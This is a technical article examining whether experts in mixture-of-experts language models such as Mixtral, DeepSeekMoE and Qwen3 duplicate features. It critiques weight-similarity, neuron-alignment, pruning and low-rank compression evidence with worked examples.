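# How much do the experts in mixture-of-experts models duplicate one another? Evidence from weights, outputs, merging and pruning

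## What experts are, and what it means for two of them to duplicate a feature

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a neural network that stores many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each input. Many large language models now use this design. These models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represent each token by a vector called its hidden state, and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In an MoE layer, a set of experts replaces the single feed-forward network. The model can hold far more parameters than it uses for any one token, so it needs less computation than an ordinary "dense" model of the same total size.

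The drawback is that whoever runs the model has to keep all the experts in memory, including those that sit idle for most tokens. Much of the research on how similar experts are therefore comes from people who want to shrink these models. If two experts do the same job, one of them could be removed. But "the same job" can mean several things, and readers easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

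### The layer and its experts

A small network called the router decides which experts run. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, describe the usual arrangement, in which the router holds one vector per expert. It takes the dot product of each of these vectors with the token's hidden state $x$, and a softmax function turns the results into positive scores that add up to 1. The $k$ experts with the highest scores are the selected experts for that token. Their scores become their gate values $g_i(x)$, and every other expert has a gate value of zero. With $N$ experts $E_1, \dots, E_N$, and leaving aside normalisation steps, the layer's output is

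$$y = x + \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i(x)\,E_i(x).$$

Suppose $k$ is 2 and the two best scores are 0.4 and 0.2. The layer multiplies the first expert's output by 0.4 and the second's by 0.2, and adds both to the hidden state. Many models rescale the selected experts' gate values to add up to 1 (here 0.67 and 0.33), and *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) assumes this rescaling in its analysis. Either way, an expert with a gate value of zero does not process the token, so what it has learned cannot affect that token at that layer.

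The experts themselves mostly share one design. Lo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*, write it as

$$E(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(W_{\text{up}}x \odot \mathrm{act}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and act is a simple non-linear function. An expert neuron is one row of $W_{\text{gate}}$, the matching row of $W_{\text{up}}$ and the matching column of $W_{\text{down}}$. The gate row determines how far the neuron switches on for this input, the up row sets the size and sign of its response, and the down column is the vector that it adds to the output. An expert's output is simply the sum of these contributions:

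$$E(x) = \sum_{j} \mathrm{act}(w^{\text{gate}}_j \cdot x)\,(w^{\text{up}}_j \cdot x)\,w^{\text{down}}_j.$$

An expert in Mixtral 8x7B, a model from the French company Mistral AI, has 14,336 such neurons.

### What it takes to store a feature

A feature is a property of the input that a network detects and acts on, such as a passage being in French or a number being a year. Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in the space of hidden states. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, write a hidden state as $h = \sum_i \alpha_i f_i + b$, where $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $\alpha_i$ is how strongly the feature is present, and $b$ is a constant. A network can hold more features than it has dimensions by letting these directions overlap, which is called superposition. One neuron may then help represent several features,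 so comparing experts by neuron is different from comparing them by feature.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats the idea that features are directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that other researchers use "feature" to mean an entry in a learned dictionary or a component of a circuit. Two studies can therefore disagree about duplicated features because they define "feature" differently.

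The definition is easy to apply in a toy model. Chaudhari and colleagues trained tiny MoE models to compress and reconstruct inputs whose features they had chosen. Each expert has a weight vector for each feature, and the vector's length is near 1 if the expert fully represents the feature and 0 if it has not learned it. A feature would be duplicated if its vectors in two experts both had lengths near 1. Nobody has such a list of features for a real language model, so researchers have to rely on indirect signs.

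A classifier can read a feature off an expert's output even if the expert has no neuron that detects it, because the expert can simply let the information through. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Output Dilution*, tested for moral content in OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI with 64 experts in each of 16 layers. He averaged the hidden states of each text, fed the result to every expert regardless of the router, and trained a linear classifier on each expert's output to tell moral from neutral sentences. Of the 1,024 classifiers, 1,020 were right more than 75% of the time, and he concluded that the experts do not specialise in moral content. That falls well short of showing 64 stored copies of a moral feature, because every expert received the same vector and the moral content was already in the model's hidden states. Classifiers trained directly on those states reached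 99.0% at their best layer. An untrained expert might well pass the same test.

### Four claims about a pair of experts

The statement that two experts are duplicates can stand for any of these:

- They have the same parameters.
- They compute the same function on every possible input.
- They compute the same function on the tokens they actually receive.
- They share some features and differ in others.

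Equal parameters guarantee equal functions. The reverse fails, if only because shuffling an expert's neurons changes its matrices and leaves the sum above untouched.

Lasby and colleagues define the gap between two experts as $\Delta_{ij}(x) = E_i(x) - E_j(x)$ and call the experts functionally identical when the gap is zero on every input. No one can check every input, so researchers average the squared gap over a sample of text. A small average can come from a slight difference everywhere or from a large difference on a few rare tokens, a distinction that matters when looking for duplicated features.

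Real hidden states also fill only part of the space in which they lie. He, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Function Over Form* that experts can have orthogonal weights that point towards regions no real input reaches, so the difference between them need not affect any token. Running every expert on every token, as Reblitz-Richardson did, risks the opposite error, because it counts agreement on tokens that the router would never send to an expert, which has no bearing on what the model does. Two experts also usually serve different tokens, so whether expert A can stand in for expert B depends on A's output for B's tokens. A may be able to replace B even if B cannot replace A.

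Partial sharing is the most likely kind of duplication and the easiest to miss. If two experts have 1,400 neurons each, and 200 neurons in one compute the same features as 200 in the other, a similarity score for the whole experts could be low even though the model stores those features twice.

### Duplication and redundancy

Redundancy is different from duplication. An expert is redundant if removing or replacing it causes little loss on a stated test, whatever the reason. For example, the only expert that handles a rare language may be redundant on an English benchmark.

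A feature duplicated in two experts can be necessary in both. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) constructs a small layer as an example. The version with five experts has five possible inputs, $a_1$, $a_2$, $a_3$, $b_2$ and $b_3$. Three experts are identical and output 1 on any of the $a$ inputs and 0 otherwise. The other two are specialists, one for $b_2$ and one for $b_3$. The router sends each input to a different expert, so the layer always outputs 1 and all five experts carry equal traffic. Deleting a copy is harmless only if its input then goes to another copy; if the router sends it to a specialist, the output drops to 0. Because traffic is equal, counting how often each expert runs doesn't distinguish copies from specialists. The importance score in the proof is a worse guide because it ranks the copies higher, so keeping the top three experts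 keeps all three copies and removes both specialists.

Removal experiments on real models leave the same ambiguity. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reports the effect of removing the selected experts with the largest gate values at one layer of OLMoE. At the layers tested between 0 and 9, removing seven of the eight selected experts raised the model's prediction loss by less than 0.083 nats on average (nats are the unit of loss with natural logarithms). At layer 15, the last, removing two raised the loss by 0.155 nats and removing seven raised it by 0.431.

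The eight early experts might all be doing the same work, or they might be doing very little. Removing a single expert shifted the hidden state by an average of 0.0041 at layer 0, compared with 0.1697 at layer 15, and Reblitz-Richardson found that OLMoE's MoE blocks produce outputs about 74 times smaller than those of the feed-forward networks in a comparable dense model. When an expert contributes that little, removing it does little damage even if its contribution is unique. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because a Qwen model showed similar growth in these shifts without the same concentration of damage in the last layer.

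Some researchers use "redundancy" even more broadly. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy*, averaged each expert's output over sample text and estimated how many independent directions those averages use, called the effective rank. In models with 64 and 128 experts per layer, this estimate and two related ones never exceeded about 65% of the number of experts. But effective rank can be lower than the number of vectors even when no two are alike. For example, three vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, use only two independent directions. Effective rank also drops when some vectors are much longer than the rest, even if all are at right angles. The finding suggests that a subset of experts can span most of the average outputs, but it does not identify a feature that two experts both store.

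### Why duplication is likely anyway

Very different tokens require some of the same knowledge. A chemistry paper and a rental contract both depend on English grammar, so if different experts process them, training tends to teach grammar to each of those experts. Dai and colleagues gave this as the main cause of what they call knowledge redundancy. Routing each token to $k$ experts adds to the overlap, because the token trains all $k$ at once.

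Load balancing may increase duplication. Without it, routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the others untrained. Developers commonly encourage a more even spread by adding a training penalty proportional to $\sum_i f_i P_i$, where $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that select expert $i$ and $P_i$ is that expert's average score. Omi, Sen and Farhadi (2025), in *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers*, argue that this sends similar tokens to several experts, which then learn the same things. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE*, trace the effect through the gradients, the signals that adjust parameters in training. When balancing forces a token onto an expert that does not suit it, the expert starts to receive gradients from that token. Experts with similar gradients become more alike, which makes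 them harder for the router to distinguish, and its choices become even more uniform. Guo and colleagues focus mainly on post-training on narrow material such as mathematics, where the tokens are already similar.

How much this matters depends on how much text the developers enforce balance over. Each device often processes a single sequence at a time, and if that sequence is on one subject, enforcing balance within it sends closely related tokens to different experts (*MoE Routing Testbed*, 2026). The usual remedy is to compute the balance over the whole training batch, so that an expert can take most of the code as long as others take most of the prose (*Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report*, 2025).

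Balancing the load across experts neither requires duplication nor prevents it. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proves that a perfectly even split of tokens among sharply specialised experts can exist, though ordinary training may not find one. In a toy example from *Expert Race* (2025), a paper on image generation, four experts each process two tokens, so the load is perfectly even. But experts 1 and 2 process the same pair of tokens, and experts 3 and 4 both process a different pair, so there are effectively only two distinct experts.

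Some models also start out with duplicates. In upcycling, developers build an MoE model from copies of a trained dense model's feed-forward network, so every expert in a layer can be identical when MoE training begins. Copies that always processed the same tokens with equal gate values would receive equal gradients and stay identical, so they diverge only because the router gives them different tokens or different gate values. Mixtral may have started this way. Its training method was undisclosed, but Lo and colleagues suspected a special scheme because Mixtral's experts resemble one another more than those of models trained from scratch.

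### Shared experts and smaller experts

DeepSeekMoE, a design from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is meant to reduce duplication. It includes one or more shared experts, which process every token without being selected by the router. If these hold the common knowledge, there is less need for the remaining "routed" experts to learn it too. *On DeepSeekMoE* (2025) supports the design with a theoretical argument that shared experts need less data than routed ones to reach the same statistical accuracy.

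Dai and colleagues tested the idea on a model with 2 billion parameters, 1 shared expert and 63 routed ones, 7 of them selected for each token. When they switched off the shared expert and ran an eighth routed expert instead, the loss on a standard text collection rose from 1.808 to 2.414. They also blocked the highest-scoring routed experts for each token, which harmed their model more than it harmed a conventional MoE model with the same initial loss. They concluded that their routed experts are less redundant. That is a fair reading under the definitions above, but it concerns replaceability. A model that has always had a shared expert will perform worse without it, and neither test compares the features that any two experts store. The number of shared experts made little difference to the loss, which was 1.808 with 1, 1.806 with 2 and 1.811 with 4.

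The same paper made experts smaller and more numerous. Splitting each expert into four and selecting four times as many for each token keeps the parameters and computation constant but increases the number of possible combinations. Choosing 2 experts from 16 allows 120 combinations, while choosing 8 from 64 allows more than 4.4 billion. Model builders have since made experts even smaller and more numerous.

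| Model | Experts per MoE layer | Selected per token | Neurons per expert | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | 14,336 | Lo and colleagues |
| Grok-1 | 8 | 2 | 32,768 | Lo and colleagues |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 64, plus 2 shared | 6 | 1,408 | Lo and colleagues |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 1,024 | Reblitz-Richardson |
| Test model with 30 billion parameters | 128 | 8 | 768 | He and colleagues |

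Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 256 experts per layer and selects 8, according to *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking* (2026).

Experts are more likely to share features in coarse models, which have 8 large experts, than in fine-grained ones, which have 128 or more small ones. With an even load, each expert in Mixtral, a coarse model, processes a quarter of all tokens and has to handle nearly every kind of text, so some sharing is hard to avoid. *MoE Lens* (2026) cites earlier work by Oldfield and colleagues in which a few experts of a coarse model cover the same unrelated concepts. With 128 experts and 8 selected per token, each expert processes only about 6% of tokens and can specialize more. The number of expert pairs in a layer also grows from 28 with 8 experts to 8,128 with 128, so the average similarity can be close to zero even when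 dozens of pairs are near-copies.

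## Comparing the weights of whole experts

Of the ways to look for duplicate experts, comparing their parameters takes the least compute. It requires only the stored matrices, without running the model on any text, and gives a measure of similarity for every pair of experts in a layer.

### Cosine similarity of flattened matrices

The usual score treats each weight matrix as one long list of numbers. The up matrix of a DeepSeekMoE 16B expert has 1,408 rows of 2,048 entries, so writing the rows one after another ("flattening" the matrix) gives a vector of about 2.9 million entries. For two experts with matrices $A$ and $B$, the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

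$$\cos(A,B)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}B_{ij}^2}}.$$

A score of 1 means that one matrix is a positive multiple of the other, 0 means that their vectors are orthogonal, and −1 means that the vectors point in opposite directions. Researchers usually compute separate scores for the gate, up and down matrices.

The formula multiplies only entries in the same position, so it compares row 1 of $A$ only with row 1 of $B$, row 2 only with row 2, and so on. If all rows have the same length, the score is the average cosine of these row pairs.

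Two matrices filled with unrelated random numbers score close to 0, with a typical deviation of 1 divided by the square root of the number of entries. For matrices of 2,048 × 1,408, that is about 0.0006, so even a score of 0.01 would be 17 times the typical deviation. This is only a rough baseline, because trained weights are not independent random numbers.

### Mixtral and the models trained from scratch

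In 2024, Lo and colleagues applied the score to Mixtral 8x7B, DeepSeekMoE 16B and xAI's Grok-1, and they added the larger Mixtral 8x22B in the version they published in 2025. Most pairs of Mixtral experts scored between 0.2 and 0.4. The experts of Mixtral 8x7B scored higher, about 0.6, when compared with the feed-forward networks of Mistral 7B, a dense model from the same company with matrices of the same size. Pairs of experts scored close to zero in DeepSeekMoE and Grok-1, which their developers trained from scratch.

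In both Mixtral models, the similarity scores were lower in the deeper layers, roughly layers 22 to 30 of 32 in the smaller model and 35 to 50 of 56 in the larger. Some layers also had one expert that was less similar to all the others, most often Expert 3 in Mixtral 8x7B. Lo and colleagues suggest that it may have learned something unique, although the router selected these outliers less often than other experts and gave them low scores.

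They took the depth trend as a reason to put more experts in deep layers, and tested the idea by training six 24-layer models with 3.6 billion parameters each. One model had experts in every layer, and the other five each had an ordinary feed-forward network in one layer instead. The model with experts in every layer averaged 39.8 over four benchmarks. Among the others, the average fell from 39.4 to 38.0 as the ordinary layer moved from position 1 to position 18, then rose to 38.9 at position 24. These differences are small, and the experiment measures where having several experts is useful, not how similar the experts are.

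### Where Mixtral's experts may have come from

Lo and colleagues conjecture that Mistral AI upcycled Mixtral from Mistral 7B, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose each expert is a common base plus its own changes, which are equally large across experts and unrelated to the base or to one another. If each expert has a cosine of 0.6 with the base, the base makes up $0.6^2 = 0.36$ of the expert's squared length, so the cosine between two experts is also 0.36. This is within the observed range of 0.2 to 0.4, so a common starting point could account for all the resemblance between Mixtral's experts. An expert that had moved further from the base would resemble both the base and the other experts less, as Expert 3 does.

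On this reading, the score measures how much of the starting point remains in the experts' weights. It is not evidence that the experts learned the same things during MoE training. It also cannot show whether the starting point was the finished Mistral 7B or a close relative, such as an earlier checkpoint.

The same pattern appears in models whose history is known. *DeRS* (2025), a paper on compressing upcycled models, reports "extremely high cosine similarity" between the trained experts and the network they were copied from. Lo and colleagues also cite the developers of Skywork-MoE, who tracked the similarity of experts during training and found upcycled experts more alike than randomly initialised ones.

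### How identical experts can score zero

The flattened score depends on the order of the neurons. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2025) notes that this order has no effect on what the network computes.

Suppose expert A has three neurons and takes a hidden state with three entries. Neuron 1 has (1, 0, 0) as its gate row, up row and down column, neuron 2 has (0, 1, 0) for all three, and neuron 3 has (0, 0, 1). The activation function, act, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. For the hidden state (2, 1, −1), neuron 1 adds 2 × 2 = 4 to the first entry of the output, neuron 2 adds 1 × 1 = 1 to the second, and neuron 3 adds nothing because act(−1) = 0. The output is (4, 1, 0).

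Expert B has the same neurons in the order 2, 3, 1. It adds up the same three contributions, so it gives the same output as A for every input. But each row of B is compared with the row of A in the same position, which is at right angles to it, so all three matrices score 0.

Multiplying a neuron's up row by any non-zero number $c$ and dividing its down column by $c$ also leaves the function unchanged, even when $c$ is −1. The table gives the scores between expert A and several altered versions of it, all of which compute exactly the same function.

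| Change to expert A | Gate score | Up score | Down score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the order 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All up rows and down columns multiplied by −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Neuron 1 only: up row times 10, down column divided by 10 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

The gate row can't be rescaled in the same way in most language models, because act is a smooth curve and doubling its input does not double its output.

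Neuron order matters even more in a full-size expert. A random shuffle of an expert's neurons leaves, on average, one neuron in its original place, however many there are. Two identical DeepSeekMoE experts with their neurons in unrelated orders would therefore score about 1/1,408, or 0.0007. Unrelated experts typically score within 0.0006 of zero. The two cases cannot be distinguished by the flattened score, so the near-zero scores of DeepSeekMoE and Grok-1 are, on their own, compatible with complete duplication.

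Some developers create hidden copies of this kind on purpose. *Mamoda2.5* (2026) builds each expert of a multimodal model by shuffling the 14,336 neurons of one dense feed-forward network and keeping the first 1,024, with a new shuffle for each expert. On average, two such experts start with 73 neurons in common. The chance that any of these occupies the same position in both experts is only about 7%, so the flattened score would usually miss all of them.

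### Aligning neurons before the comparison

Neuron alignment fixes this by reordering one expert's neurons to match the other's before comparing them. It gives a score $s_{ij}$ to each neuron $i$ in one expert paired with each neuron $j$ in the other, then finds the one-to-one pairing $P$ with the largest total, $\sum_i s_{i,P(i)}$. This is an assignment problem, so called because it has the same form as assigning workers to jobs.

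Taking the best available pair at each step can miss the pairing with the highest total score. Suppose A's first neuron scores 0.9 with B's first and 0.8 with B's second, while A's second neuron scores 0.8 with B's first and 0.1 with B's second. Taking the 0.9 pair first leaves only the 0.1 pair, for a total of 1.0. Pairing each of A's neurons with the other one of B's gives 1.6. The Jonker-Volgenant algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total without trying every possibility.

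Neuron scores can come from the weights or from activations on sample text. Both methods come from research on pairs of separately trained networks. Researchers often find that if they first align the neurons of two such networks, they can move in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's with little loss of accuracy along the way. Tran and colleagues extended this result to pairs of separately trained MoE models.

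Lo and colleagues used the Jonker-Volgenant algorithm to align the neurons of experts within the same model, in several layers. They measured how much this changed the neurons' order, using Kendall's τ. τ is 1 if every pair of neurons keeps its relative order, −1 if every pair reverses, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

In Mixtral, τ averaged 0.75, which means that about 87% of pairs kept their order, and alignment raised the similarity by only about 0.001. This consistent order may be better evidence of a common origin than the similarity score. Neuron numbering is arbitrary, so matching neurons would not be expected to occupy the same positions in experts with separate origins. Lo and colleagues also noticed that neurons with the same number often had similar activations in different Mixtral experts, a pattern they rarely saw in DeepSeekMoE.

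τ was −0.0002 for DeepSeekMoE and −0.0003 for Grok-1. Experts that start from independent random weights should give a value near zero whether or not their neurons match, so the cosine similarities after alignment are more informative. Lo and colleagues report that these remained "around 1e-2", or 0.01. They list the "order of growth" as 100 for both models without defining it. It is presumably a ratio, because a cosine never exceeds 1 and so could not rise by 100.

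They aligned the gate, up and down matrices separately. Reordering an expert's neurons preserves its function only if each neuron's gate row, up row and down column move together, so using a different order for each matrix changes the function.

However, aligning each matrix separately gives a score at least as high as any common order for all three matrices would. A reversed sign could still hide a match in the up and down matrices by turning a cosine of 1 into −1, but this can't happen in the gate matrix. If two DeepSeekMoE experts were shuffled copies of each other, their gate matrices would have scored 1 after alignment. Typical pairs in the layers tested scored lower, so they are not complete copies, but they could still share a small group of neurons, which would barely change the score.

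### How high unrelated experts score after alignment

Alignment raises the scores of unrelated experts too, because it picks the best match from many candidates. Two random vectors with $d$ entries have a cosine of about $\pm 1/\sqrt{d}$, or ±0.022 for the 2,048 entries of a DeepSeekMoE neuron's gate row. The best match among $n$ random candidates is much higher, approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{d}}.$$

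With 1,408 candidates this gives 0.084. The table applies both yardsticks to the models in this section.

| Model | Entries per row | Neurons per expert | Typical chance deviation, no alignment | Approximate best match by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4,096 | 14,336 | 0.0001 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 2,048 | 1,408 | 0.0006 | 0.08 |
| Grok-1 | 6,144 | 32,768 | 0.0001 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2,048 | 768 | 0.0008 | 0.08 |

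The formula gives slightly high values, and the true average is a little lower still with one-to-one pairing, because each neuron can be matched only once. For matrices of DeepSeekMoE's size, alignment would still raise the score for random weights from about 0.0006 to about 0.07, roughly the same hundredfold increase that Lo and colleagues list. Their aligned scores of "around 1e-2" are about what random weights would produce if that figure is an order of magnitude, and lower if it means exactly 0.01. In either case, the scores are not evidence that the experts have neurons in common.

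Moving whole neurons avoids the problem of separate orders. *Shape Mutating Expert Compression* (Chakrabarti, Roy and colleagues, 2026) joins each neuron's gate, up and down weights into one vector before solving the assignment problem. For experts as wide as DeepSeekMoE's, these longer vectors lower the best match expected by chance to about 0.05.

Their method can still miss duplicates with reversed signs, because it pairs neurons by the squared distance between the joined vectors. Suppose the gate, up and down parts each have length 1. The squared distance from the original neuron is 0 for an identical neuron, about 6 for an unrelated one, and 8 for one that has the same function but reversed signs in its up and down parts. The method would therefore pair the original with the unrelated neuron rather than the sign-reversed duplicate. Among neurons that reach the same function from independent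 random starts, about half should have reversed signs. A search for duplicates would have to try both signs for each pair and also correct for scale.

The chance formula also assumes idealised random weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) takes more care with a related question, whether two models had independent random starts. It simulates copies of each model that would have been equally likely if the two were independent, then checks whether the real pair is more similar than the copies. Among 210 pairs of open models, it correctly identified every pair that was not independent. For two experts, a researcher could compare the real score with scores obtained after shuffling one expert's neurons. Mixtral's scores of 0.2 to 0.4 should fall sharply after shuffling. A score near zero would stay near zero, so the researcher would learn nothing about duplication from it.

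### Averaged gate rows and newer models

Lo and colleagues also tried removing the effect of neuron order with less computation. They averaged all the rows of an expert's gate matrix into a single vector, did the same for the up matrix and for the columns of the down matrix, and compared the averages between experts. The up and down scores hardly differed from those for the flattened matrices, but the gate scores were substantially higher.

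Averaging can make two experts look similar even when their gate rows don't match, because it keeps what all the rows have in common and shrinks the rest. Suppose that every gate row in two DeepSeekMoE experts contains the same small component, accounting for 1/1,408 of its squared length, and that the rest is unrelated noise. Averaging 1,408 rows shrinks the noise to about the size of the common component. The averaged score is then 0.5, while the flattened score is 0.0007. A slight tilt of all neurons towards or away from the typical hidden state could produce such a component.

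Averaged gate rows do have some relation to routing. Lo and colleagues found that, across pairs of experts, the similarity of gate averages accounted for 40% of the variation in the similarity of router vectors in DeepSeekMoE, 33% in Mixtral 8x7B and 15% in Grok-1, averaged over layers. In many of Grok-1's later layers, experts with more similar router vectors had less similar gate averages. The up and down averages had almost no relation to the router vectors in DeepSeekMoE and only a weak one in the other models.

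Chakrabarti and colleagues found something similar in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer. They describe the experts' weights as "near-orthogonal" but do not give the cosines. They do report how well a pair's cosine predicts whether the router selects the two experts together more often than chance. In five layers, the correlation was between 0.09 and 0.21 for the gate matrix and between −0.03 and 0.02 for the up and down matrices. They conclude that experts selected together respond to similar contexts but compute different things, and so are "complementary, not redundant".

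The data do not support the second half of that conclusion. If the neurons are in unrelated orders and their signs are arbitrary, the cosine similarities of the up and down matrices would be close to zero even for experts that compute the same function. The gate matrix could show a weak correlation because reordering its rows does not change a component common to all of them. Chakrabarti and colleagues align neurons later, when they compress the model, but do not report how much the alignment raises the similarity.

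*DIMoE-Adapters* (2026) makes the same leap for a vision-language model whose experts are add-on modules trained for successive tasks. It takes cosines close to zero as evidence that these modules are "nearly orthogonal rather than redundant".

A layer's average score is even less informative than the scores of individual pairs, because it has a lower limit. The mean cosine among $N$ vectors cannot fall below $-1/(N-1)$, which is −0.143 for 8 experts but only −0.008 for 128, so in a layer with many experts a mean of zero is already close to the minimum. *Beyond Magnitude* (2026) uses this limit to judge an 8-expert model whose router has a separate matrix for each expert. The mean cosine between these matrices was −0.026 with the load-balancing penalty and −0.004 without it. The paper attributes the difference to load balancing, but the matrices are router parameters, so the result does not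 concern the experts' own weights.

### From weights to origins and functions

A high flattened score between large matrices is very unlikely to arise by chance, so it is good evidence that two experts have a common origin, but a low score does not rule one out because developers now have several ways to vary the starting weights. *SPRI* (2026) lists plain copying, adding noise, re-initialising part of each copy, and taking the experts from separately trained dense models. Its own method splits a matrix into mutually orthogonal pieces and builds the routed experts' down matrices from different pieces. *Marco-MoE* (2026) describes cutting one dense feed-forward network into slices and re-initialising some of the weights. Experts from different slices start with different neurons, even though they come from the same network.

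Experts with a shared origin can also function differently. At a cosine of 0.6, two matrices of equal length differ by a matrix about 0.9 times as long as either. Even at 0.99, the difference is 14% of their length. The effect on outputs depends on whether the difference lies in directions that real hidden states occupy. *Geometric Regularization in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that the overlap between experts' outputs was about 1,000 times the overlap between their weights, with no significant correlation between the two over seven measurements. Lo and colleagues, by contrast, found that average output similarity broadly followed weight similarity in Mixtral, though Grok-1's experts produced similar outputs despite near-zero weight similarity.

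Compression results are inconclusive about whether experts with similar weights can replace one another. Chakrabarti and colleagues group the experts in each layer into clusters, keep the most used expert in each cluster intact, and store the others as small corrections to it. They tried clustering experts by weight distance and by how often they are selected together. With about half of Qwen3-30B-A3B's expert parameters removed, the model scored 42.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, when clustered by weights and 54.1% when clustered by joint selection, compared with 77.8% for the original model. But clustering by weights was slightly better on three of the other four tests.

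Neither version depends on finding similar experts. If two experts' weight vectors are orthogonal and equally long, the difference between them is 1.4 times as long as either one, so storing an expert as a correction to another is harder than storing it from scratch. Chakrabarti and colleagues acknowledge that starting from zero can be better than starting from another expert. Their method can still preserve much of the model's performance because it keeps the most used expert in each cluster intact. In their measurements, the 64 most used of the 128 experts in a layer handled 94.5% of the routed traffic.

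## Looking for shared parts inside experts

A layer can store much of its content twice even when every pair of its experts has a low similarity score. Suppose a layer has ten experts of equal size, and each expert shares a different tenth of its features with each of the other nine. Only the remaining tenth is unique to that expert. If each feature has its own neuron, all neurons' weight vectors have the same length, and the vectors for different features are orthogonal, every pair scores 0.1 even after perfect neuron alignment.

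The ten experts store 100 tenths in total. Each of the 45 pairs shares a different tenth, which is stored twice, and the unshared parts add 10 more. That makes 55 different tenths, so the ten experts hold only 5.5 experts' worth of distinct features.

We cannot tell this from the pair scores, because a layer with far less duplication can have the same scores. If all ten experts shared the same tenth, every pair would again score 0.1, but the layer would hold 91 different tenths. The last column of the table gives the share of the experts' squared weights that their average accounts for, after lining up matching neurons across all ten experts.

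| What the experts share | Score of every pair | Distinct features, in experts' worth | Captured by the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 10% |
| The same tenth in all ten | 0.1 | 9.1 | 19% |
| A different tenth in each pair | 0.1 | 5.5 | 19% |

The effect is stronger in layers with more experts. If every pair of the 128 experts in a Qwen3-30B-A3B layer shared six of their 768 neurons, a different six each time, each pair would score about 0.008, well below what alignment produces by chance. Yet the layer would hold only 64.5 experts' worth of distinct neurons. A neuron-by-neuron search would easily find the copies, because each would have a cosine of 1 with its double, while the best chance match for a gate row among the other experts' 97,536 neurons has a cosine of only about 0.1.

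### One common matrix plus remainders

Some compression methods look for shared content by writing each expert's matrix as a common part plus a remainder:

$$W_e \approx W_{\text{shared}} + B_eA_e.$$

Here $B_e$ and $A_e$ are thin matrices whose product has rank $r$, so its rows are all combinations of the same $r$ rows. The smaller $r$ is, the less storage the remainder needs. If a small $r$ gives a good approximation, each expert differs from the common part in only a few directions.

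With a single common matrix, this approach depends on content that most experts share. The average captures 19% in both of the last two rows of the table, so this approach could not tell them apart. It also does badly when there are many experts. The average of 128 mutually orthogonal experts of equal length, for example, captures only 0.8% of their squared weights. Chakrabarti and colleagues say this is why D²-MoE, an existing method with one common matrix, performs poorly on Qwen3-30B-A3B. With about half of the expert parameters removed, the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) rose from 8.5 to 23.6. Their own method, LorExperts, keeps one full expert per cluster instead, and reached 12.2 when it clustered experts by joint selection.

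The error that remains at a given rank depends on how compressible the remainders are. Chakrabarti and colleagues measured the compressibility of single expert matrices, averaging over the gate, up and down matrices of 12 experts in each of three layers. The table compares their figures with approximate values for a matrix of the same shape (768 × 2,048) filled with independent random numbers.

| Rank | Storage relative to the full matrix | Squared weights kept, Qwen3 experts | Squared weights kept, random matrix |
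|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 11% | 26.0% | 19% |
| 200 | 36% | 56.0% | 48% |
| 311 | 56% | 72.0% | 66% |
| 558 | 100% | 92.8% | 91% |

At rank 558, the two thin matrices take as much storage as the original and still lose 7% of it. Each expert was compressed on its own, so these figures don't measure how much the experts share. They do suggest that what is left of an expert after removing the common part will take a lot of storage unless the common part makes up most of the expert.

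LorExperts uses remainders of rank 64. If two experts are orthogonal and equal in length, and their difference compresses as well as a single expert does, a rank-64 remainder leaves an error of 1.48 times the expert's squared length. Replacing the expert with zeros would leave a smaller error, equal to its squared length. LorExperts' benchmark scores are therefore not evidence of a large common part.

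Chakrabarti and colleagues also tried arranging the shared parts in a tree, where experts on the same branch share some corrections as well as the common matrix. If experts came in families and sub-families, the tree should leave less error than a flat arrangement for the same storage. On one layer of Mixtral 8x7B, compressed about 7.5 times, the tree raised perplexity by 0.112 and the flat arrangement raised it by 0.105, but the difference was within the noise over three runs. After some fine-tuning, the increases were 0.099 for the tree and 0.098 for the flat arrangement. The test doesn't support the idea of nested families in that layer. It would not detect the pattern in the ten-expert example, where each expert overlaps with all the others, because no grouping into branches fits that pattern.

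### A pool of shared bases

A pool of smaller shared matrices can represent content that only some experts have in common. Cao, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Low-rank Basis Factorization for Data-free Mixture-of-Experts Compression*, approximate each expert's matrix as

$$\hat W_i = A_i\,\Phi\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_{ij}\,U_jV_j\Big).$$

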